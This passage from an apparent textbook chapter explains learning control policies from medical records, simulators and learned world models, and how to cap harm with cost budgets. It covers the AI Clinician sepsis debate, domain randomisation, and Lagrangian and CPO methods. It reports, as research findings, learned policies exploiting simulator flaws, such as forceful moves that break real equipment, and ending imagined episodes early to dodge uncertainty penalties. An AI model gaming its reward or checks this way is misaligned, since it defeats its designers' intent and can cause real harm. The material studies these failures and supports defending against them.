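Komorowski and colleagues repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the policy with the best cautious estimate from importance weighting. In the 128 test hospitals, its median score was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses had the lowest death rate. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

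The size of the claimed benefit is a reason to doubt it. A score of 84.5 implies a death rate of roughly 8% or less, but 16.4% of these patients died. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed for 10 to 15 years.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), had described the main problems five months earlier. In their data, importance weighting gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because the only matching records came from patients who had needed neither drug, most of whom survived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids statistical off-policy evaluation, partly for this reason.

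The finding that patients did best on the recommended doses has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the same pattern whether the recommendation came from their own learned policy, was random, or was no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so large gaps go with more deaths even when the recommendation is useless.

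Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs had also scored higher than the doctors in most of Komorowski and colleagues' 500 models. They argued that the method can largely leave hard cases out of a policy's score. If the policy differs from the doctors when a patient is very sick, that patient's death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against the policy. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, and the record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a drug for low pressure.

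Jeter and colleagues built their own version using data from 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for patients. They argued that one odd case proved nothing about it, because Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only patients who received both drugs. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave, so its score couldn't have come from withholding treatment. When they simulated the doctors' policy in their model, it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared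 with 22.5% in reality.

They were right that the re-creation is weak evidence about the original system, but their other answers don't settle the main question. The simulation shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy, whereas the claim was about a different policy. If doctors choose an action 5% of the time, the records contain enough examples to study one such decision but far too few to study a sequence of 14. The records could help identify treatments worth testing, but they couldn't show that the AI Clinician would save lives.

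### Tests since then

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked how often the AI Clinician made four kinds of dangerous decision, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. It made 6% fewer of these decisions than the doctors had, and 12% fewer after retraining with penalties for them. This is useful evidence that the system avoids some obvious mistakes, but it comes from old records. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had reasons that the records lack, for instance that a patient with low pressure was otherwise fairly well. They also report an off-policy score of 99.5 for the original system, which on the 2018 scale would mean that almost everyone survived.

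The next step was to try the system on current patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes two studies. In the first, off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice on batches of patient data, where it couldn't affect anyone's care. The second would run the system at the bedside in four British intensive-care units, with 64 doctors and patients in total, to prepare for a large randomised trial. It was due to finish in June 2023. Three years later, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* still listed its status as "unknown" and had no results.

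There is somewhat more evidence for programs that only warn of sepsis and leave the treatment to doctors. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient visits. When staff responded to its alerts within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. But the staff decided which alerts to answer, so confounding may explain some of the difference. Another program, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it caught only 33% of cases.

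In the newest study of treatment advice, Sivaraman and colleagues used a different model, trained on data from 21,065 patients. When they used importance weighting to evaluate it on 6,928 other patients, it scored higher than the doctors overall. It did significantly worse relative to the doctors in two kinds of complex case, where its estimated scores were slightly below theirs. They then tested its advice on six complex cases with the 228 physicians. Always following its recommendations would have given an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians working alone.

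Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, mainly because they adjusted poor advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the expert panel judged written cases, not real outcomes. Still, the experiment showed that the advice was weakest where physicians most needed help and that its effect depended on how they used it, both of which a single average score from records would have missed.

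### When relying on records did the harm

Experimenting on patients is sometimes safer than relying on records. In the 1980s and 1990s, many observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In one of the largest, the American Nurses' Health Study, users had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart, and by the end of the 1990s about 15 million American women were taking them.

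The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, put this to a randomised test. It assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody has recorded. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks outweighed the benefits. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were

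- 7 more cases of coronary heart disease
- 8 more strokes
- 8 more blood clots in the lungs
- 8 more invasive breast cancers
- 6 fewer colorectal cancers
- 5 fewer hip fractures.

One explanation is confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off already. Timing also mattered, because studies that compared current users with other women could miss those who fell ill soon after starting and then stopped. In 2008, Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, following women from the time they started hormones. The overall protection against heart disease disappeared. Most of the remaining difference from the trial came from differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up. So the records contained better evidence than the original analyses had drawn from them.

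The trial also had a coverage problem, because the women in it were 63 on average, while most women who take hormones for hot flushes start much younger. Its results are therefore evidence against giving hormones to older women to prevent heart disease, but weaker evidence about short-term use around menopause.

At the trial's rates, the 8,506 women assigned to hormones had about 140 extra cases of the four harmful conditions over the 5.2 years. At the same rates, a million women taking these hormones outside the trial would have had about 3,100 extra cases every year. Refusing to run the trial because of the risk to its participants would have left far more women exposed to a harm that nobody could detect.

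The usual ethical condition for such an experiment is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty should be judged across the community of experts, so one doctor's strong hunch doesn't rule out a trial. If experts already have good evidence that one option is worse, it is wrong to assign people to it. Assigning people to smoke would be unethical for this reason, and the records on smoking are strong enough that no such experiment is needed.

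A controlled experiment is more responsible than relying on records when experts are uncertain, a plausible hidden confounder could explain the benefit seen in the records, and many people will get one treatment or the other anyway. Researchers should also be able to detect harm early and stop. The OVISS policy for vasopressin seems to meet these conditions. An untested dose that might destroy a patient's kidneys before any test showed damage would fail the last one.

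### The ethics of using other people's data

Patients whose treatment is recorded in hospital files have already borne its risks. Their doctors were trying to help them, whereas a learning program that explores would choose some doses partly to gain information. Using the files adds no physical risk for these patients and may spare others the same mistakes. Gottesman and colleagues say it would be unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health.

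Most people in the files never agreed to this use of their data. For the AI Clinician, ethics committees allowed research on anonymised records without asking each patient. That seems reasonable when the risk to privacy is small and asking everyone would be impractical. The case for skipping consent is weaker when a company stands to profit, and Jeter and colleagues pointed out that Philips, which supplied the data from the 128 hospitals, also sells healthcare analytics. The planned bedside study excluded patients who had opted out of research, which gives people some control with little burden on the research.

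Consent matters even more for future patients. If a hospital adopts a policy on weak evidence from records, its patients become subjects in an experiment without a control group, and without having agreed to take part. In a trial, researchers ask patients for consent and design the study to find out whether the policy works.

Delaying a new policy can also lead to deaths. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sepsis kills about 48,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. If a new policy would prevent 2% of these deaths, each year of delay means 960 preventable deaths. If it would instead increase deaths by 2%, using it everywhere at once would kill 960 more people a year until somebody notices. When the two are equally likely, immediate release saves no lives on average, while a trial can show which is true and so save lives later. The better the evidence from records, the harder it is to justify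 a long delay, especially if the hospital can introduce the policy gradually and watch the results.

A policy that saves lives overall may still harm some patients. Li and colleagues give an example in which four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30 points, but half of the decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 points and halves the rate of harm. Many people would gladly make that trade. With real patients the choice is harder, because each record shows the result of only one treatment. Any estimate of how many people a policy would harm therefore depends partly on an assumption that the records can't test.

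## Practising in simulators and learned world models

Unlike a patient's record, a simulator lets a learner return to the same state, try a different choice and see the result, as often as its owner can pay for the computing. What it learns is only as good as the simulator, which engineers can write by hand or train from records as a world model.

### Hand-built simulators

To simulate a robot, engineers enter the shape, mass and joints of each part, and a physics program calculates how everything moves. (Software agents have an easier equivalent, the sandbox, which is an isolated copy of a computer system.)

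Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used a simulator to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a series of requested positions. A cluster of 384 computers ran many simulated hands at once and produced about two years of experience every hour. The policy needed about 100 years of experience, which took 50 hours. A single real hand would have broken before gaining that much experience. Even in the short tests at the end, the real hand broke often enough that repairs were one of the team's main problems. In the simulator, dropping the block subtracted 20 points from the reward, and the next attempt started at once.

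The simulator was still a rough copy of the real hand. The real hand's motors pull on tendons, while the simulated ones turned the joints directly, and the simulated fingers were rigid, while the real ones give a little. Andrychowicz and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match the hand as well as they could, but thought a policy trained in it was unlikely to work well on the real hand.

### Varying the physics at random

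Their solution was *domain randomisation*, which means training in many slightly different simulators instead of one. At the start of each episode, the program drew new values for the physics from ranges such as these:

| Property | Range, compared with the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the block and of each part of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
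| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

The team also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. For the program that located the block in camera images, they varied the lighting, colours and camera positions.

A policy fails in most of these simulations if it depends on one exact value of friction. One that works in all of them will probably work on the real hand too, provided the real values lie within the simulated ranges. The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust during an attempt. After five seconds of handling a block, its memory showed whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, even though sizes varied by only 5% either way.

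In simulation, the hand completed a median of 50 rotations in a row, the most a trial allowed. On the real hand, the median over ten trials was 13, and single trials ranged from 1 to 50. The real hand completed a median of 2 with a policy trained without randomised physics, and 0 with one trained without any randomisation. Randomisation therefore made the policy usable on the real hand, though its median was about a quarter of that in simulation.

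Randomisation also made learning slower. Without it, the policy reached the same simulated performance after 3 years of experience instead of 100. Some newer simulators, such as the one in *Isaac Lab* (2025), can make the variations harder as the policy improves, so that it doesn't face the full range from the start.

Randomisation protects only against differences that the engineers thought to include. The hand managed just a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because nobody had randomised how objects roll. Blocks sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

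A robot's visual input can matter as much as the simulator's physics. The surgical robot in *SimRetract* (2026) learned entirely from simulated demonstrations to take over a retractor (a tool that holds a wound open) from a surgeon. It grasped the tool in 94% of simulated attempts and 90% of real ones. When its developers removed a mask that marked the instrument in the camera image, the simulated rate fell only to 88%, but the real rate fell to 22%. Tests in simulation alone would have missed most of the mask's effect.

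### How practice finds a simulator's mistakes

A learner practising in a simulator looks for whatever earns the most reward there, so if the simulator wrongly favours an action, the learner will tend to find it and make it a habit. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning when taking the maximum of uncertain estimates, but a learner practising in a simulator can search far more options. With a million independent estimates, the expected overestimate is about 4.9 standard deviations. More practice in a flawed simulator can therefore make a policy worse in reality while its simulated score keeps rising.

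In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) measured this on eight tasks for a robot arm with a four-fingered hand. They first cloned a policy from 90 to 170 human demonstrations per task, then let it practise in a simulator, either freely or with restrictions. The table gives average success rates.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real robot |
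|---|---|---|
| Clone of the demonstrations | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| After unrestricted practice | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| After restricted practice | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unrestricted practice in simulation cut the real robot's success rate by more than half. To push a ball into a goal, the policy had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. When screwing in a light bulb, it used so much force that it pulled the lamp stand off the table. A policy can therefore learn behaviour that is harmless in simulation but dangerous on a real robot.

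The restriction works through the clone, which turns the camera's view and a set of normally random numbers into an action. Yu and colleagues left the clone unchanged and trained a second program to choose the numbers. Practice could then make the clone's better actions more frequent, but could otherwise add only small corrections. Each task had only 8 to 24 real-world trials, but a difference of 52 percentage points over the eight tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

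The results also depended on what the demonstrations covered. On a cube-picking task, the team added 40 recordings of clean grasps, and the policy succeeded 40% of the time after practice. When they instead added 40 recordings in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again, the policy succeeded every time. The clone did no better with one set than the other. The recorded mistakes helped because they gave the policy ways to recover during practice.

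Simulated scores can still be useful for comparing policies. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on a real arm, but comparisons between policies mostly carried over. Simulated scores are a poor guide to policies that were trained in the same simulator. In Yu and colleagues' results, unrestricted practice beat the clone in simulation but lost to it in reality.

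### Dreamer 4: practising in a model learned from recordings

Nobody has written a physics program for every situation an agent might face, and a learned world model avoids the need for one. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 in three phases, using only 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions.

1. **Learn to predict.** One network compresses each video frame into a short code. A second network, the world model proper, predicts the code of the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action.
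2. **Learn to copy.** The same network then learns to predict which action a player took and whether it earned a reward. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, and each gives a reward on completion. This yields a policy by behaviour cloning, together with a reward predictor.
3. **Practise in imagination.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the reward predictor scores it. After a run of such steps, reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if things went better than expected, and less likely if they went worse.

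In the second phase, half of the clips showed a player completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues kept these clips out of the world model's training, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often. A world model for the glass-stacking arm would have the same fault if its engineers had deleted the recordings of breakages.

In the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. In each state it equals

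0.3 × Σ π(a|s) × ln[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

where π₀ is the clone from the second phase and the sum is over all actions. Suppose there are only two actions, and practice would raise the probability of one of them to 50%. If the clone chose that action 30% of the time, the penalty is 0.03. If the clone chose it 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.48. The policy can thus change how often it uses familiar actions at little cost, but it needs a strong reason to adopt something the players hardly ever did.

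The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. A fixed list of 25 steps determined which task the agent attempted next. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. All four agents used the same recordings, but one of the clones began as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images.

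| Item | Clone trained from scratch | Clone built on a vision-language model | Clone built on the world model | Dreamer 4, after imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Much of the improvement came before any imagined practice, when learning to predict video made the clone far better. Practice then added almost nothing on stone pickaxes. It helped most on the harder items, and cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to about 13. Only seven episodes produced diamonds, all of them by the agent that had practised. If practice had made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, so the gain is probably real. But the agent still failed to get a diamond 993 times in 1,000, so it is far from useful.

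Hafner and colleagues tested the world model itself by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. The new model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, whereas an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed for no reason.

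The model needed few recorded actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the player's actions, its predictions reached 85% of the score it achieved with all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. This matters for robots because videos of people handling objects are plentiful, but recordings that include a robot's motor commands are scarce.

But the model still needed footage of a place to predict well there. In one test, its training videos included recorded actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, not for the underworld, yet it predicted the results of actions in the underworld quite well. An earlier version trained without any underworld videos made poor predictions there. The same is probably true of dangers. If no recorded player ever fell into lava, the model has no evidence that lava kills. The penalty for straying from the clone's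 behaviour gives some protection, since the clone would seldom step into lava either, but imagined practice can't teach the agent that lava is dangerous.

Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could steer the imagined robot to flip a bowl or move a towel. This tested only the model's predictions, and no policy trained this way controlled a real robot.

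### Using disagreement as a warning

Policies exploit learned models too. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), they often moved into situations for which the model had little data. *WoVR* (2026) describes plain practice in a world model as vulnerable to hallucinations, which are predicted events that would not happen in reality. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy may also have exploited their model, which gave it an implausibly high score.

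One warning sign is disagreement between several models trained on the same records. Where the records are plentiful, the models learn much the same thing, and elsewhere their guesses differ. For M models with predictions f₁ to f_M and an average prediction μ, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement as

u(s,a) = (1/M) × Σ ‖f_m(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²

Suppose five models predict how far a glass will tilt when the arm lets go. For a familiar grip they predict 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 degrees, so the variance u is 0.4. For a strange grip they predict 0, 2, 5, 10 and 33 degrees, so u is about 144. One of the five predicts no tilt for the strange grip, so a policy that practised in that model alone would have adopted it.

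Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used five predictors for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and replaced the reward r during imagined practice with

r − λu

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but in testing it often collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked well. Li and colleagues then trained a world model on about an hour of recordings from the real robot, and the resulting policy walked on the real machine. A competent policy had produced those recordings, so they contained no falls. The penalty was meant to keep the new policy in situations like the recorded ones, where the model had enough data.

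In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested how far this kind of warning can be trusted by rebuilding the system and comparing its disagreement with its actual errors. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 imagined steps, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement had been the right size. Correcting this would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100, so no single λ is right for both.

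The five predictors also shared most of one network, which limited how much their predictions could differ. Five separate models did better but were still far too confident. Even separate models can all be wrong in the same way. If the records show only plastic tumblers, every model may predict that a dropped glass will bounce.

The penalty can also create a loophole. In some models whose predictors disagreed more, Singh's policies learned to end their imagined episodes immediately, which stopped the penalties.

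Choosing the world model that makes the best predictions is not a safe rule either. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can grow. Singh found that a model trained to predict one step at a time had 10% less error after one step than a model trained on its own longer predictions, but twice as much after 100 steps. Better prediction also did not guarantee better walking. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the original model, all of which predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports that a model that stayed coherent for much longer made no clear difference to the policy. Singh's tests used simulated recordings and a physics model built for the purpose, so the exact numbers may not hold for the real robot. Anyone choosing between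 world models should compare the policies they produce, and at least some of that comparison has to happen on the real machine.

### Tests on real robots

Several groups had robot policies practise in world models in 2026. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes the most careful comparison, which tested three policies on four tasks, with 200 trials per policy. A cloned policy succeeded 31% of the time. After practice in an ordinary world model it succeeded 39% of the time, and after practice in one that the developers had aligned with the robot's real physics, 51%. The 8-point gain could be due to chance, but the 20-point gain is very unlikely to be.

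*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) examines an error in which the imagined robot doesn't carry out the policy's actions. On four tasks, policies that practised in a model that followed actions more closely had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than policies that practised in an existing model. On two of the tasks, practice in the existing model brought no improvement or made the policy worse. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is three successes, but the rate was higher on all four tasks.

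Other results vary widely. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), learning from a world model's feedback raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In the WoVR experiments, an earlier method of imagined practice gained 13.4 points on a precise robot arm but only 3.4 on a less precise one. WoVR's own method, which tries to limit the effect of the world model's errors, raised one widely used policy's success by 22.3 points. *HaWMPO* (2026) takes a related approach, scoring how unrealistic each imagined sequence looks and reducing the influence of the worst ones. The gain was smallest in *DexWAC* (2026), where imagined practice raised success on a simulated benchmark from 65.5% to 67.75%.

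Practice in a world model can therefore improve a real robot, and the gains tend to be larger when developers deal with the model's errors directly. The evidence comes from the developers' own tests on a few tabletop tasks, where a failed grasp does little harm. The best policy in GroundedDream still failed about half the time, which is acceptable for picking up pens but not for handing instruments to a surgeon.

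### Driving

Driving is harder to model because other people respond to what the car does. Recordings from a fleet show only how people responded to that fleet's cars, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on them may not capture how people would respond to a car that drives differently. Suppose the recorded cars always waited for a gap before joining a motorway. The recordings then contain no evidence about whether other drivers would brake for a car that didn't wait. If the model wrongly predicts that they would, the policy will learn to push in.

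*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving policy that practised inside a world model, where each of its actions changed what happened next. In 1,000 simulated test scenes, it drove more safely than a leading alternative and about as efficiently, partly because it adjusted its speed as the situation changed. But if the simulated drivers in the test brake too readily, as they did in training, a policy that forces its way into traffic will pass the test. Someone has to drive that way among real people to find out how they react.

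## Setting a budget for harm during learning

When an agent can't learn enough from records and simulators, it has to act in the real world, where some of its mistakes will do damage. The owner of the glass-stacking arm may accept a few broken tumblers an hour but not dozens. To account for this in training, the owner can subtract a penalty from the arm's reward for each breakage, or set a limit on breakages and have the learning algorithm adjust the penalty until the arm meets it.

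### Why a fixed penalty is fragile

Suppose a skilled arm can spend an hour in three ways, and each broken glass costs it p points:

| Way of working | Glasses stacked | Glasses broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 | 100 − 10p |
| Careful | 60 | 2 | 60 − 2p |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is below 5, the arm scores highest by working fast and breaking glasses. If p is above 30, it scores highest by standing still. It works carefully only in between, and the owner would need to know all these numbers in advance to find that range.

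Even a penalty in the right range can stop a beginner from learning. An untrained arm that stacks 5 glasses an hour and breaks 20 scores 5 − 20p, which is negative for any penalty p above 0.25. With a penalty of 10, the arm scores higher by standing still, so it may never become skilled enough to work carefully.

Achiam, Held and colleagues saw both failures in one experiment, reported in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. The ant strayed outside the safe zone a great deal when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

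Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty matches a given safety requirement. OpenAI's announcement of their work, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. OpenAI instead proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate and raising the fine until the car meets it.

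### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds two things to the ordinary model: a cost for each action in each state, separate from the reward, and a limit d on the total. The learner has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. The limit d is the *cost budget*. A designer can also define several costs and give each its own budget.

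*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best policy may have to make some choices at random. For example, if the arm's budget is 4 breakages an hour, it can work fast a quarter of the time and carefully the rest. It then breaks 4 glasses an hour on average and stacks 70, compared with 60 if it always works carefully. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. With a penalty below 5 the arm always works fast, between 5 and 30 it always works carefully, and at exactly 5 every mixture of the two scores the same.

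If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can find the best policy exactly by linear programming. Otherwise, the learner has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

### A price that adjusts itself

The usual approach is the *Lagrangian method*. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is the current price of harm. After each batch of experience, the price changes to

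λ + α × (measured cost − d)

or to zero if this is negative. The number α sets how fast the price moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price: it rises while cost is above the budget, and can fall once the policy is safely below it.

Learning the penalty for violations can work better than guessing it. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a controller with a learned penalty violated its temperature limits less often, and by smaller amounts, than controllers with fixed penalties. But early in training it followed the demand for power closely and violated the limits, because the penalty had not yet risen.

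A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the arm's budget is 20 broken tumblers per 1,000 attempts, and the policy and the price both change after every 1,000. As the arm learns to work faster, its breakages rise by 10 a round, and each unit of price lowers them by 10. With α = 0.1, a price that starts at zero develops like this:

| Round | Price λ | Tumblers broken | Next change in price |
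|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The cycle then repeats forever. A steady penalty of 1 would hold breakages constant, but when the penalty first reaches 1, the arm is already breaking 30 tumblers. The penalty keeps rising until breakages are back at 20, by which time it is too high to hold them there. The average over a cycle is exactly 20, so someone who looked only at the average would think the arm had kept to its budget throughout.

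In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of their simulated tasks. They attribute this to the penalty weight depending only on the sum of past excesses. Raising α made the swings smaller and eventually removed them, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

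The researchers added a term proportional to the current excess. In the example, if this term is 0.1 times the excess, the penalty per breakage jumps to 2 in round 3, breakages return to 20, and the penalty then settles at 1. Real learners are noisier, but the extra term damped most of the oscillation in the experiments and kept rewards fairly high. Another term, which responds when harm starts to rise, removed the initial overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

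Researchers are still working on this instability. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it widely recognised even with a single price, and finds it worse when a neural network sets a separate price for each state, partly because the network can set the price too high in safe areas near a hazard. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their controller cut violations by up to 74% and average harm by up to 67%, partly by starting with a looser budget and tightening it gradually. If the arm's budget starts at 60 breakages a round and tightens towards 20, with a tightening speed of 0.1 per round in their formula, the schedule alone permits a total of about 800 breakages above the final budget. That may be acceptable for tumblers, but the schedule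 would be a poor way to limit injuries.

### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during learning, not just the last one, to stay close to the budget. Their method, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), recalculates the penalty for harm from scratch at every update. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and whose predicted harm is within the budget. The policies must be close because the predictions are based on states that the current policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others.

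They prove that the new policy's expected total cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest distance the policy may move in one update, measured the same way as in Dreamer 4's penalty for differing from its clone. ε is the largest change in expected total cost, across all states, from taking a single action from the new policy instead of the old one.

The guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is d + 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a strict guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. The bound also assumes accurate estimates, and an excess can occur at every update. If a step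 takes the policy too far over the budget, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

In their experiments, CPO did much better than the bound, keeping harm close to the limit on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end, but harm spiked during training. With this method, the simulated ant stayed roughly within its budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the existing penalty was suddenly too low.

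### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built a larger test, Safety Gym, in 2019. It has 18 simulated tasks with safety constraints. In each task, one of three robots must reach a goal, press a button or push a box through a cluttered space. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 against the budget, which was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

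Researchers had often compared safety during learning by looking at graphs. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the *cost rate*, the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. The table gives average results as a percentage of those for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. TRPO is another such algorithm, and CPO is a constrained form of TRPO.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost rate over all of training |
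|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget by the end of training, but by then they had caused about a quarter as much harm as a learner with no constraint. They also lost most of the reward. The four-legged robot learned to walk well without a constraint but earned almost no reward with either method.

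CPO's poor result contradicted the 2017 comparison. Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors in harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original version used as a safety margin, so the two studies did not test exactly the same method.

The budget itself allowed a great deal of harm. Most runs lasted 10 million steps, so a robot that kept exactly to its budget would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. The four-legged robot trained for ten times as long, so it would have taken 2.5 million. Unsafe steps do no damage in a simulator, but few real robots would survive that many.

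An owner also cannot set the budget to zero. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tried this on Safety Gym tasks, and the Lagrangian methods became so unstable that they failed to earn a reasonable reward.

### Controlling cost while collecting data

Most constrained methods use each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discard it, which is wasteful when experience is slow or dangerous to collect. *Off-policy* methods reuse old data, so they need less new experience. But they often explore by trying actions that look promising, without any limit on harm, and they tend to underestimate harm for the same reason that offline learners overrate untried actions.

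Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, address both problems with a method called COX-Q. It starts from the action that the current policy would take and shifts it as follows:

- If the predicted cost is within the budget, it shifts towards higher reward, but only as far as the budget allows. For example, with a predicted cost of 4, a budget of 5, and 0.5 of extra cost per unit of movement, it moves at most two units.
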